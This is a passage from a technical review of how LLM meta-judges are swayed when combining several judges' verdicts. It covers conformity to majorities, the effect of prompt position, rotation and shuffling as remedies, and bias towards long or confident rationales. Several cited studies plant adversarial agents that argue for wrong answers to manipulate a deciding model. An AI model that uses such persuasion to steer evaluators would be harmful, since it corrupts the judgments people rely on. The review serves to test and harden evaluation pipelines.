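| Real verdicts without reasoning | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| Real verdicts with reasoning | 93.9% | 100% |

Four-fifths of the rise in agreement came from a second look in which the judges saw nothing from their peers. Seeing peers' real verdicts added 6 points, and seeing excerpts of their reasoning added another 4.3 (uncertainty range 0.7 to 8.1). The experiment doesn't establish why a second look alone raised agreement. The judges may have corrected hasty first verdicts, or the new wording may have pushed them all in the same direction.

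Without peers, unanimity in the control still rose so far that many judges must have moved towards a majority they couldn't see. The 96.3% figure therefore includes some changes that seemed to follow the display but would have happened anyway.

Shu reports that 89.5% of the changes in the random-verdict condition followed the displayed majority, but this is weaker evidence of steering than it seems. Each random verdict had an 82% chance of being "correct", to match the judges' usual rate, so with six verdicts about 99% of the majorities (leaving out ties) would be "correct". The 89.5% is therefore almost the same as the share of changes from "incorrect" to "correct", and judges might favour that direction on a second look even without seeing any verdicts. Better evidence of steering is that judges agreed with each other less when shown random verdicts than when shown none, which suggests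 that the random verdicts pulled some judges away from where they would otherwise have converged.

The excerpts had a limited chance to persuade the judge, because each was short and the judge had to give its verdict first. Shu notes that adding them also made the prompt longer and changed its layout, so even the 4.3 points may not come from the arguments.

#### The programs that dropped out

Shu discarded a program as soon as any judge's reply lacked a readable verdict, which removed 277 of the 600 in the first round of discussion. The blind vote had split four to three on 31.1% of the discarded programs, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. The results therefore describe fairly easy programs and underrepresent the cases where a meta-judge would be most useful.

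One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 losses. Even without it, unanimity among the other six judges rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round. Shu found the same pattern in a smaller test on mathematics problems, where unanimity rose from 73.8% to 97.2% and unanimous errors rose from one to seven.

#### Judges who have voted and a fresh meta-judge

Every judge in this study had given a verdict before it saw the others. A fresh meta-judge has no earlier verdict, so the rates at which judges switched verdicts don't apply to it. The majority might affect it less, because it reads both sides at once, or more, because it has no view of its own to compare with theirs. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), a fresh judge that read five agents' reports alongside the source material accepted their shared false conclusions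 about as often as a vote did.

The second-look control serves the same purpose as the fresh judgment in a test of a meta-judge. Without it, agreement that a model would have reached from the case alone can be mistaken for anchoring. Shu's results also support building the pool from the judges' blind verdicts, because hardly any dissent remains for the meta-judge to read after a discussion.

### How large the majority has to be

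Five other studies vary the conditions more widely, but their evidence is indirect because none of them uses a pool of evaluations. In these studies, a model answers a question after seeing other participants' answers, or solves a puzzle with other participants. Three of the studies test whether a single dissenter weakens the majority's influence, with mixed results.

In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 400 humanities questions that it answered correctly and confidently by itself. Other small models then argued for a wrong answer chosen in advance. When three of four models argued for the wrong answer and the fourth argued for the right one, Llama switched to the wrong answer on 12.75% of questions. When all four argued for the wrong answer, it switched on 80.25%. With panels of five and six, the switch rate also made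 a large jump only when the panel was unanimous.

That held when the arguments were in a user message. Chat models receive their input as messages labelled by sender, and when the researchers put the same arguments in messages labelled as Llama's own earlier output, three out of four were enough to make it switch on 60.25% of questions. The effect of a majority therefore depends on where in the prompt a developer puts it.

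The sharpness of the jump depends partly on how the researchers measured it. They ended each prompt with words that forced Llama to name an option next, and inferred its choice from its internal activations. Without the forced ending, and with the measure recalibrated, the switch rate in user messages rose from 36.25% with three opponents to 68% with four. Unanimity still made the largest difference, but Llama switched much more often with three opponents than it had in the original measurement.

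*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, a set of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions that a model answers after six other agents. It defines the conformity rate as the share of questions that a model gets right alone and wrong in the group. For Llama3-70B, this rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6% as the number of agreeing agents went from six to three, with an especially large drop between six and five.

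Those figures come from a version of the test in which the six agents give wrong answers in earlier rounds and the right answer in the last one, so a model that gets the last question wrong has rejected the group's answer. The fall from 69.9% to 32.6% therefore shows that Llama3-70B distrusted a united group more than a divided one, not that it followed the majority.

A single dissenter among the six agents had the opposite effect on Qwen2-72B, raising its conformity rate from 30.0% to 39.9%. (Weng and colleagues present this as a test in which the agents had earlier been right, but elsewhere they give 30.0% as the figure for the version in which the agents had been wrong.) *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that large models conformed less with each additional ally, while small and medium ones kept conforming until the wrong answer was nearly outnumbered.

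In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) varied the size of a unanimous group. They tested six recent models with groups of one, two, five and ten fictitious participants who all gave the same answer. The average effect grew up to five participants and then changed by less than 3 percentage points. None of the groups included a dissenter, so this result is compatible with any of the findings about divided groups.

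The studies therefore disagree about whether one dissenter is enough to stop a model from following the majority, and they differ in models, tasks and prompts, so there is no obvious way to reconcile them. A five-to-two split like the one on the page-count patch could have little influence on one meta-judge and a large influence on another. A developer would have to test the model with the prompt they intend to use.

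### Stated agreement and weak arguments

Telling a model that the arguments agree can sway it more than the arguments themselves. Kumarappan and Mujoo gave Llama three anonymous arguments for the wrong answer, and it switched on 35.75% of questions. When they added a closing line saying that all three perspectives agreed on that answer, the rate rose to 81%. Naming the models that supplied the arguments did not raise it further.

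Agreement is only part of the explanation, because the closing line also named the wrong option. When the researchers replaced that line with a plain statement that this option was correct, Llama switched on 69.75% of questions. With the same statement and no arguments, it still switched on 64%. Llama switched more often when told that "3 out of 3" sources agreed than when told "100 out of 100" (82.25% against 64.75%), perhaps because the prompt contained exactly three. A developer who adds a tally such as "five of seven judges say correct" to a meta-judge's prompt may therefore sway its verdict, even though the meta-judge could count the judges' verdicts itself.

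The quality of the arguments mattered mainly when they appeared in a user message. The researchers also had the three models write deliberately weak, almost nonsensical arguments, which reduced the switch rate in a user message from 75.75% to 30.25%. In messages labelled as Llama's own output, the rate fell only from 97.75% to 93%, and in messages labelled as a tool's output it was close to 100% with either kind of argument. The comparison is imperfect because about one in five of the "strong" arguments accidentally supported the right answer. When the researchers removed the affected questions, strong arguments in a user message produced a switch on 85.2% of the rest.

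Dissent was also largely effective without an argument. Replacing one of the three models' arguments with an argument for the right answer cut the switch rate in a user message from 75.75% to 5.25%. Replacing it with only a statement of disagreement and the right answer still cut the rate to 13.25%. If this carried over to evaluations, the vague complaint about the page-count patch would reduce the majority's influence almost as much as the failing input would, even if the patch were sound.

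### Stronger models and close calls

Within a family of models, larger ones usually resist a wrong majority better. In BenchForm's simplest test, which has no earlier rounds, six agents give the same wrong answer. Qwen2-7B abandoned its right answer on 95.3% of questions, and Qwen2-72B on 28.9%. For Llama3, the rate was 61.1% with 8 billion parameters and 14.7% with 70 billion. Llama3.1's rate fell from 35.3% to 9.2% between the same two sizes, but the 405-billion-parameter version did no better, at 10%.

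A model can also resist a wrong majority because other agents' answers have little effect on it. When the six agents were right, Llama3.1-70B adopted their answer on only 12% of the questions it had got wrong alone. Qwen2-7B did so on 98.7%, so it followed the group almost regardless of whether the group was right. Of the Qwen2 and Llama models, Qwen2-72B came closest to distinguishing right group answers from wrong ones. It adopted the group's right answer on 56.1% of the questions it had got wrong alone, about twice the rate at which it adopted a wrong one.

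Models of similar size can also differ widely in how often they switch. In *Not Just RLHF*, four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters faced the same three opponents, and their switch rates ranged from 8.3% for Qwen-2.5-7B to 87.2% for Mistral-7B. Versions of the four models without the training that teaches a model to please its users switched at least as often in 10 of 12 comparisons. This kind of deference, which many researchers attribute to that training, therefore seems to arise earlier, when a model learns to predict text.

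Stronger models were also better at abandoning a wrong majority answer in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, by Wu, Li and Li (2025). Three models discussed logic puzzles in which every character is a truth-teller, a liar or a spy who may do either. When a model started out in a mistaken majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended with the right answer in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30%, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in 3.6%. These rates reflect both conformity and ability, since a model in a mistaken majority made the mistake itself and may be unable to solve that part of the puzzle. Every model that started in a correct majority stayed right more than 97% of the time.

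Discussion helped a great deal in these puzzles, in contrast to Shu's results. With six characters, the share of puzzles the group solved completely rose from 6% to 46.7%. One reason for the contrast may be that the majority in Shu's study was already right on nine programs in ten, which left little to gain. A proposed solution to a logic puzzle is also easy to check against the characters' statements. But Wu and colleagues had no condition in which each model reconsidered its answer alone, so some of the gain may have come from the extra time.

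The most capable models still follow a group when the question is a close call. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou adapted Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people judged the length of lines after hearing others give the same wrong answer. They had six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, fill the blank in ten sentences. Each model first did this 100 times using any word, to show which words it preferred. It then chose among four words, again 100 times, with and without a list of other participants' answers. The listed participants all gave the same word, one that the model chose less often on its own.

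With ten participants, the share of trials in which a model picked the group's word rose by:

- 49 percentage points if the word was another one the model had often written itself
- 30 points if the model had never written it but it was close in meaning to the model's favourite
- 24 points if the two were only somewhat similar in meaning
- 0 points if the meaning was very different

One sentence described the view from a mountain top. When GPT-6 Sol saw no participants' choices, it always chose "breathtaking" over "spectacular". When two participants had chosen "spectacular", it chose that word in 99 of 100 trials. It never chose "obstructed", however many participants had chosen it. For words the models already used, ten participants shifted Claude Opus 5.5's choices the least, by 33 points, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's the most, by 73.

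Choosing "spectacular" isn't an error, and other people's choices are reasonable evidence about which of two suitable words fits better. The experiment therefore doesn't show that these models would accept a wrong verdict. It also used answers without rationales. It does suggest that a majority will influence a meta-judge most when the meta-judge finds both verdicts plausible, such as a 3 and a 4 on a five-point scale. Once a meta-judge has worked out that the patched function returns 4 pages for 9 results, "correct" should no longer be a plausible verdict, however many judges gave it.

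## Order and number of rationales, and what shuffling repairs

The seven rationales about the page-count patch have no natural order, because the judges worked separately and the order in which they finished has no bearing on the code. But a prompt is a sequence, so the program that builds it has to pick one of 5,040 possible orders (7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1).

When most language models process a word, they can use earlier words but not later ones, a restriction called causal masking. The first rationale can therefore influence how the model represents the other six, but not the reverse. According to *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), causal masking biases a model towards early text because each further layer of the network builds on representations that already contain that text. The components that encode each word's position work against this bias by weakening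 the links between distant words.

The start and end of a prompt often have more influence than the middle, forming a U-shape. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) found this shape in untrained networks, and ordinary training did not remove it. In that paper's theory, the peak at the end covers only the very last token. A meta-judge's prompt often ends with instructions, so the last rationale may gain little from that peak. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) derives broader profiles of influence, in which the last rationale could gain more.

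These theories concern the influence of words, and experiments on whole texts disagree about which position has the most influence. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025), summaries of several news articles were closest in meaning to the first article. In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, a model that combined five other models' answers did better when the more accurate models' answers came last. Both results are indirect evidence, but a developer cannot assume that the first position has the most influence.

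### The weight of the first review

The closest study of order in evaluations is about conference reviews. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Social Psychology and LLM Reasoning*, estimated how strongly each review affected the final decision on a paper when GPT-4o wrote the metareview. They model the probability of acceptance as

P(accept) = σ(*ξ*₁*s*₁ + *ξ*₂*s*₂ + … + *ξ*ₙ*s*ₙ)

Here *s*ᵢ is the score from reviewer *i*, *ξ*ᵢ is the weight of that review, and σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. If order had no effect, the weights should be about equal. On 50 papers from PeerSum, a collection of reviews from two machine learning conferences, the first review had a weight of 0.255 for GPT-4o and 0.193 for the human committees.

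The gap is weaker evidence of an order effect than it looks. The weights don't have to add up to 1, so a model that reacts more strongly to every score will have a larger *ξ*₁ even if it treats all the reviews alike. Comparing *ξ*₁ with the same model's other weights would be more informative than comparing it with the human *ξ*₁. Chen and colleagues also state a logistic formula but fitted the weights by least squares, which is normally used for straight-line relationships. Their sample of 50 papers is small for estimating up to five weights.

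The study also never reordered the reviews. First reviews may differ from later ones in, for example, their level of detail, and GPT-4o may respond to that difference more than people do. Moving the same review from first to last place would show whether GPT-4o gives it extra weight because of its position or its content.

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to give the model one review at a time. The model compares each new review with its summary so far and reconsiders if the two conflict. The method still depends on order, because the initial summary comes entirely from the first review.

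### What happens to the first item after shuffling

Two studies from 2026 rearranged the items, but their evidence is indirect. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models write short answers from several conflicting pieces of evidence, then estimated how much each piece had contributed to the answer. A small separate model calculated the answer's probability given each possible subset of the evidence. Yang and colleagues measured a piece's contribution as the average rise in log probability from adding it, then converted these contributions into shares.

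| Type of conflict | Average number of pieces | First piece's share, Llama-3.1-8B | Same, after shuffling | GPT-OSS-20B, after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different people or things share a name | 2.9 | 69.0% | 59.0% | 55.2% |
| Answers differ in level of detail | 5.4 | 38.4% | 35.3% | 27.4% |
| Opinions differ | 4.5 | 35.0% | 47.4% | 46.5% |

Equal shares would be roughly a third, a fifth and a quarter. Yang and colleagues conclude that shuffling doesn't fix the bias. It can't do so within a single prompt, because some piece always comes first. If "first" means first after the shuffle, as their conclusion implies, shuffling only changed which piece benefited.

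All seven models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, used the first piece of evidence most, though stronger models usually used the pieces more evenly. On a scale from 0 (equal use of every piece) to 100 (use of only one piece), GPT-5 scored between 20 and 30, and Llama-3.1-8B between 34 and 42.

Yang and colleagues also tried changing the model's internal activations. They recorded the activations for each piece of evidence alone, averaged them, and then shifted the model's activations towards that average while it read all the pieces together. On questions about facts that change over time, this raised Llama's accuracy from 19.5% to 38.7%. But a different adjustment, which made the model rely more on the evidence as a whole without balancing the pieces, already raised it to 34.7%, so most of the gain may have little to do with position. The method also requires access to the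 model's internals, so it can't be used with models available only through a company's interface.

Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, had three small models rank films or books for a user. Each list had 15, 25 or 50 candidates, and each model ranked it 20 times, with the candidates in a new random order each time. They read the rankings directly from the models' output probabilities, so the same prompt always gave the same ranking and every change came from the order of the candidates.

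They measured consistency in three ways: whether the model's preference between two candidates depended on where in the list they stood, whether all its preferences fitted a single overall ranking, and how well the complete rankings from different orders agreed. The three measures ranked the methods in the same order. For 25 films and Llama-3.2-3B, the agreement between complete rankings works out as follows:

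| Method | Pairs of films ranked the same way in two orders | Relevant film in the top five | Model calls per list |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking | 82% | 55.6% | 1 |
| Average of three shuffled orders | 87% | 54.8% | 3 |
| Pick the best, remove it, reshuffle the rest, repeat | 91% | 56.3% | 25 |
| Statistical correction for position (STELLA) | 56% | 59.2% | Up to 10, plus calibration |

With a single ranking, films early in the list reached the top five less often than later ones, the opposite of Yang and colleagues' result. STELLA made the chances more even across positions and put a relevant film in the top five most often, but its rankings of the same films agreed on only 56% of pairs, barely more than chance. A method can therefore give films similar chances at every position on average while its individual rankings still depend heavily on order.

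### Adding more items

Longer lists can also make models less accurate. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave models questions with exactly one right option and increased the number of options. GPT-5.4's accuracy at picking a medical diagnosis fell from 98.5% with 5 options to 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640. Small models declined much faster. Phi-4-mini fell from 85.0% with 5 options to 9.0% with 160.

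Prompt length doesn't explain most of this. Lin and colleagues added up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text without adding options. Accuracy on the diagnosis task fell by an average of 2.5 to 6.5 points, depending on the model. Accuracy hardly fell, or rose, on a task of finding relevant passages.

The models also chose too often from the start of the list. With 160 diagnoses, three open-weight models made between 46% and 81% of their choices from the first fifth, although the right answers were spread evenly. This bias remained when the researchers numbered the options in reverse, so it was caused by the order of the options rather than by their low numbers.

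This evidence is indirect and probably exaggerates the danger for a meta-judge, because every option that Lin and colleagues added was wrong. An extra judge may add a correct verdict or find a new fault. The results are most relevant when one rationale has the decisive evidence and each new one makes it harder to find.

The number of candidates can matter even when no single prompt contains all of them. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026), a model wrote programs over several rounds, drawing on sets of its earlier attempts. Raising the number of candidates per round from 8 to 128 took about 16 times as much computation but lowered final accuracy by 6 points. One kind of unusable response had spread from round to round. When the researchers kept only the better-scoring half after each round, larger pools of candidates improved accuracy.

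No published test seems to have given a meta-judge dozens of rationales about one case. Ma and colleagues, for example, pooled at most four. In the nearest experiment, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), language models summarised sets of opinions from public consultations on policy questions and tended to under-represent minority views. A meta-judge with the same tendency could overlook the 9-result input among dozens of approvals. But these were opinions rather than evaluations of a piece of work, so the summarisers had no code or proof to check them against.

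### Splitting a large pool into groups

One way to handle a long list is to divide it. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for olympiad mathematics that includes GenSelect, a method in which a model reads summaries of several candidate solutions and picks the most promising one. Each summary can have up to 2,048 tokens, so 16 of them use at most 32,768. For larger pools, the system draws groups of 16, makes eight selections and takes a majority vote over the selected answers. The competition's time limit kept GenSelect out of the winning entry, so its results come from separate tests.

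Those results became unstable with more than 32 candidates, which Moshkov and colleagues attribute to no longer being able to show every solution in one prompt. This can hurt a lone correct candidate. If eight random groups of 16 are drawn from 64 candidates, each candidate has a one-in-four chance of being in any group and will appear in about two of them. Even if the model picks the correct candidate both times, it gets only two of the eight votes, so it can still be outvoted, as it could in a vote on the original pool.

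A knockout tournament avoids this, because every candidate appears once in the first round. In Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues' *GenSelect* (2025), 64 solutions compete in four groups of 16, and the four winners go into a final. That takes five comparisons, compared with 63 if solutions compete in pairs. Group size barely affected accuracy on 256 competition problems. With QwQ-32B as both solver and selector, one tournament scored between 72.1% and 72.6% for groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16, while voting scored 68.4%. A majority vote over eight tournaments added 0.4 to 1.3 points.

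A tournament can still eliminate the right candidate early, and later rounds cannot restore it. Lin and colleagues found that this happened more often as the list grew. Grouping still raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy with 160 options from 57.5% to 71.0%, but took 42 calls per question instead of one. Shuffling the whole list several times and choosing among the winners scored 76.5% with an average of 5.76 calls. But Lin and colleagues also report that five runs with different random orders averaged 54.4%, below the result of a single call, so the benefit of shuffling is uncertain.

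With rationales, the model could pass on every specific fault it finds in each group instead of a single winner. The 9-result input would then reach the final round even if the rationale containing it was less polished than an approval. No study described here has tested this on evaluations.

### Shuffling seven rationales

The worst arrangement is a fixed order in which the same judge always comes first, because that judge then gets any advantage of the position in every case. Running the meta-judge several times doesn't help if the order stays the same. For example, the final judge in the puzzle-solving system of *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reads all the candidate solutions in three separate runs, always in the same order, and the paper lists this as a limitation.

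Choosing a random order for each case removes the systematic effect of order without extra model calls. Over 1,000 cases, each of seven judges comes first about 143 times, so none is consistently favored by its position. But each case is still judged in only one order, and its verdict may depend on that order.

To deal with a single case, the program rotates the rationales. It moves the first one to the end, runs the meta-judge again, and repeats until every rationale has been in every position once. In the table below, A to E are the five approvals of the patch, F is the vague complaint, and G contains the 9-result input. The verdicts are invented and assume that the meta-judge notices G's input only when G is first, second or last.

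| Order | Position of G | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A B C D E F G | 7 | Incorrect |
| B C D E F G A | 6 | Correct |
| C D E F G A B | 5 | Correct |
| D E F G A B C | 4 | Correct |
| E F G A B C D | 3 | Correct |
| F G A B C D E | 2 | Incorrect |
| G A B C D E F | 1 | Incorrect |

With one random order, this meta-judge gives the right verdict, "incorrect", three times in seven. A majority vote over the rotations always gives "correct", by four to three, so the verdict is stable but wrong. Averaging can't fix this because the meta-judge misses G's evidence in most positions.

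Rotation works perfectly only if position has a simple effect. Suppose the meta-judge's leaning is a sum in which each rationale's strength *s*ᵢ is multiplied by a weight *w* that depends on its position. After seven rotations, every rationale has had every weight once, so

average leaning = (*w*₁ + … + *w*₇) / 7 × (*s*₁ + … + *s*₇)

and all seven count equally. *BayesBench* (2026) proves a similar result for answer options. If each position adds a fixed amount to an option's probability, averaging over *K* rotations cancels the bias exactly, and it takes *K* calls instead of one for every possible order. In the invented example, the meta-judge either uses G's evidence or misses it completely, and a vote over yes-or-no verdicts discards the strength of each leaning, so the cancellation fails.

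Rotation also keeps neighbours together. F, the vague complaint, comes directly before G, the specific one, in six of the seven orders. Running each order backwards as well would put F before G in half of the 14 orders. Shuffling each case's rationales once before rotating them needs only seven orders and would at least vary the neighbours from case to case.

Seven independent shuffles are an alternative, but a given rationale then has a 34% chance of never coming first. A balanced design prevents such gaps. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) used one in evaluation, where judges chose from a list of possible scores and each score appeared exactly twice in every position across the lists.

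#### Cost and combining the verdicts

Seven rotations need seven meta-judge calls, which brings the total to 14 calls, including the seven judges, instead of 8. If the case takes 2,000 tokens and each rationale takes 500, one prompt has 5,500 tokens before instructions, and seven prompts have 38,500. The calls can run at the same time, so the delay need not be seven times as long. Shorter rationales would use fewer tokens but could leave out important evidence.

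For verdicts such as "correct" and "incorrect", the simplest way to combine the seven results is a majority vote, which cannot tie with seven calls. For scores, the mean or median keeps more information than a vote. If the meta-judge gives probabilities, averaging them preserves the difference between a narrow and a confident verdict.

A stricter rule gives a verdict only when the orders agree. *Rehearse* (2026), which uses language models to judge proposed changes in automated research, shows the judge each pair of options in both orders and discards the verdict if the results conflict. This reduced the spread between runs from 5.1 to 1.7 points but left some pairs without a verdict. For the patch, a four-to-three split would send the case to a person or a program that runs the code, and either could confirm the 9-result input. Requiring all seven orders to agree may leave too many cases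 undecided, so a developer could accept six out of seven and check the rule on cases with known answers.

#### What a changed verdict reveals

Ayyagari found in repeated runs that some verdicts change even without reordering, so a verdict that changes between orders doesn't prove an order effect. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, reran GPT-4.1 on the same 500 comparisons of two models' answers. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the comparisons.

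A test of order therefore needs repeated runs in the same order as a baseline. If 5% of verdicts change across those runs and 12% change when the rationales are reordered, order accounts for about 7 points. Without the baseline, a developer would attribute all 12 points to order. The developer also has to compare individual verdicts, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall score.

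Over many cases, the rotations also show which positions matter. For each position, a developer can count how often the final verdict matches the verdict of the rationale placed there. Every rationale appears equally often in each position, so a higher match rate for one position points to an effect of position rather than a better judge. Seven verdicts on a single case are too few for this comparison, but a split among them is still a warning that the case is close or that the meta-judge is missing something in some orders. Agreement is less informative, because all seven prompts contain the same five approvals, and a meta-judge that follows the majority will give the same wrong verdict in every order.

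## Length, tone and apparent expertise, and what truncation costs

Rotation puts every rationale in every position, but it doesn't change how long or confident a rationale is. A meta-judge may follow a long or confident rationale because it contains more evidence, such as a second failing input, or only because it looks better, with more sentences, firmer wording or neater formatting.

Surface features such as length are sometimes evidence of whether a rationale is correct. Suppose a developer finds that 60% of the correct rationales in past pools were long, compared with 40% of the wrong ones. Being long then multiplies the odds that a rationale is correct by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, which turns an even chance into 60%. A meta-judge that cannot check the case would be right to lean slightly towards long rationales. But a failing input that it can confirm is much stronger evidence than length.

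### Holding the evidence fixed

To separate the two explanations, an experiment has to vary a rationale's length and its claims independently. For the page-count patch, that takes four versions of the dissenting rationale, one short and one padded with the 9-result input, and one short and one padded without it. The code, the other six rationales, the stated verdict, the position in the prompt and the formatting have to stay the same. The table shows invented results for the share of runs in which the meta-judge gives the right verdict, "incorrect".

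| Dissenting rationale | Short | Padded |
|---|---|---|
| With the 9-result input | 80% | 82% |
| Without it | 30% | 45% |

This meta-judge uses evidence, since including the input adds 50 points to the short version. Padding adds only 2 points with the input but 15 without it, so extra words partly substitute for a reason. The experimenter should also pad the approvals, in case longer prompts make the meta-judge more critical. To test the effect of confident wording, the experimenter could change "this probably fails" to "this certainly fails" and keep every factual claim the same.

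*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) includes a padding prompt that instructs a model to add relevant but redundant phrases and no new information. Someone still has to check that the output follows these instructions.

Researchers have run such tests on judges that read answers, so the results are indirect evidence about how models read rationales. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so the fair verdict was a tie. The bias score, which is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. In 25 other pairs, Soumik cut one answer off so that it was incomplete, and each judge chose the complete answer at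 least 88% of the time.

The direction of length bias also varies among reward models, which give answers numerical scores. *One Bias After Another* (2026) had them choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to school mathematics problems. AllenAI-Llama-8B chose correctly 81.2% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 56.2% when it was verbose. An older model, DeBERTa, showed the opposite pattern, choosing correctly 49.5% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. After a correction for length, DeBERTa was right about 46% of the time in both conditions, so its success with verbose solutions seems to have come from their length alone.

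Padding can also affect what a judge writes. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), five open-weight models judged pairs of answers, one of which was padded with fluent but redundant text. With a standard prompt, 30% to 55% of their explanations matched the padding in their rhetoric, and the explanations shifted even when the verdict did not. A pool of rationales can so contain praise for an answer's thoroughness that only reflects its length, and a meta-judge may treat that praise as a reason to prefer the answer.

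### One deciding model and five peers

The broadest test of what makes a written opinion persuasive used answers to questions, so it is indirect evidence too. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, gave one deciding model a question and the opinions of five peers in random order. Each opinion consisted of an answer and a rationale, which was normally one sentence long. Some of the peers were adversaries, and all the adversaries on a question were instructed to argue for the same wrong answer.

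The questions came from three collections:

- BBQ has short stories that invite stereotypes about gender or race. In the ambiguous stories, the text does not settle the question and the right answer is "unknown". In the clear ones, the text identifies the right person.
- MMLU-Pro has difficult exam questions with ten options. The study used 1,400 of them.
- MetaTool asks whether a user's request needs an external tool, and which of ten tools fits it.

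#### The number of adversaries

Six models each took the deciding role: Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, Gemma 3 12B, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In this part of the study, the peers were copies of the deciding model. The table shows the deciding model's accuracy, in percent, alone and with peers, of whom zero to five were adversaries.

| Deciding model and questions | Alone | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
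|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, ambiguous gender stories | 99.3 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 93.7 | 56.5 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, clear gender stories | 83.4 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 65.1 | 40.2 | 27.3 | 19.7 |
| GPT-4o, clear gender stories | 93.3 | 93.5 | 93.0 | 91.0 | 65.9 | 49.7 | 38.8 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro science questions | 46.8 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 47.8 | 41.2 | 29.3 | 19.5 |

Most models held up against one or two adversaries but did much worse against three. Ko and colleagues treat this as conformity, but they did not compare the deciding model with a vote. When three of five peers give the same wrong answer, a vote is always wrong, so GPT-4o's 65.9% on the clear stories is far better than voting. But GPT-4o reached 93.3% alone, so it would have done best to ignore its peers in that situation.

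The prompt probably increased their influence. It told the deciding model to choose "based on the responses generated by other agents" and not to explain its choice, so most of the models could not work through the question before answering. The reasoning model o4-mini could, but it also lost accuracy against GPT-4o adversaries. When the number of adversaries rose from two to three, its accuracy fell from 98.6% to 66.8% on ambiguous stories about race but only from 98.8% to 88.4% on the clear stories, so having the answer in the text helped somewhat.

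#### More capable peers

Ko and colleagues then changed which model wrote the wrong opinions. With three adversaries, Qwen2.5 7B scored 29.9% on MMLU-Pro when the adversaries were copies of itself and 22.6% when they were Qwen2.5 14B. The same change lowered its score from 46.4% to 28.0% on a task that tests whether a model can tell if a request needs a tool. With only one adversary, using the stronger 14B model lowered the MMLU-Pro score by just 1.2 points.

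Ko and colleagues call this perceived expertise. The deciding model was not told which model had written each opinion, so it could infer expertise only from the text. Stronger models may sound more expert, but they may also find better arguments for a wrong answer, and the experiment does not separate these two effects. In an ordinary pool, the stronger judge is usually right more often, so following it would be sensible. The instructions to the adversaries removed this link between strength and accuracy.

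As the deciding model, Qwen2.5 14B scored lower on MMLU-Pro against three copies of itself (31.3%) than against three GPT-4o adversaries (35.1%). GPT-4o is the more capable model, so capability was not the only factor. Ko and colleagues suggest that a model is more easily swayed by text from its own family. If so, a meta-judge from the same family as one of the judges could favor that judge's rationales even without seeing any names.

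#### From one sentence to three paragraphs

To test length, the researchers used a single adversary and lengthened its rationale from one sentence to three sentences, five sentences, one paragraph and three paragraphs. The table gives the deciding model's accuracy with the shortest and longest rationales.

| Questions | Qwen2.5 7B, one sentence | Three paragraphs | Qwen2.5 14B, one sentence | Three paragraphs |
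|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous gender stories | 97.9% | 94.0% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Clear gender stories | 77.2% | 74.0% | 81.4% | 71.9% |
| Ambiguous race stories | 94.0% | 90.4% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| Clear race stories | 85.8% | 82.7% | 91.4% | 81.2% |
| MMLU-Pro, all subjects | 38.8% | 36.9% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Is a tool needed? | 57.8% | 56.9% | 56.0% | 53.5% |
| Which tool? | 73.8% | 72.6% | 69.3% | 68.1% |

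Most of the losses are small. The exception is the larger Qwen model, which lost about 10 points on the clear stories, while the smaller model lost about 3. On the clear gender stories, lengthening the single adversary's rationale did a little more than half as much damage as replacing a helpful peer with a second adversary.

The larger model's weakness may be related to the kind of error a long argument can induce. When a story is clear, an adversary can argue that the text doesn't settle the question, and each added sentence can raise another doubt. In one example, a man has just started getting counseling at a crisis center, and a woman there is an experienced therapist who was able to help. The question is who provides counseling. After a five-sentence argument that the story leaves this open, Qwen2.5 14B chose "not enough information" over the correct answer, which several peers had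 given. When a story is ambiguous, the adversary has to argue for naming a person without evidence, and the model's caution about unsupported answers makes it harder to persuade.

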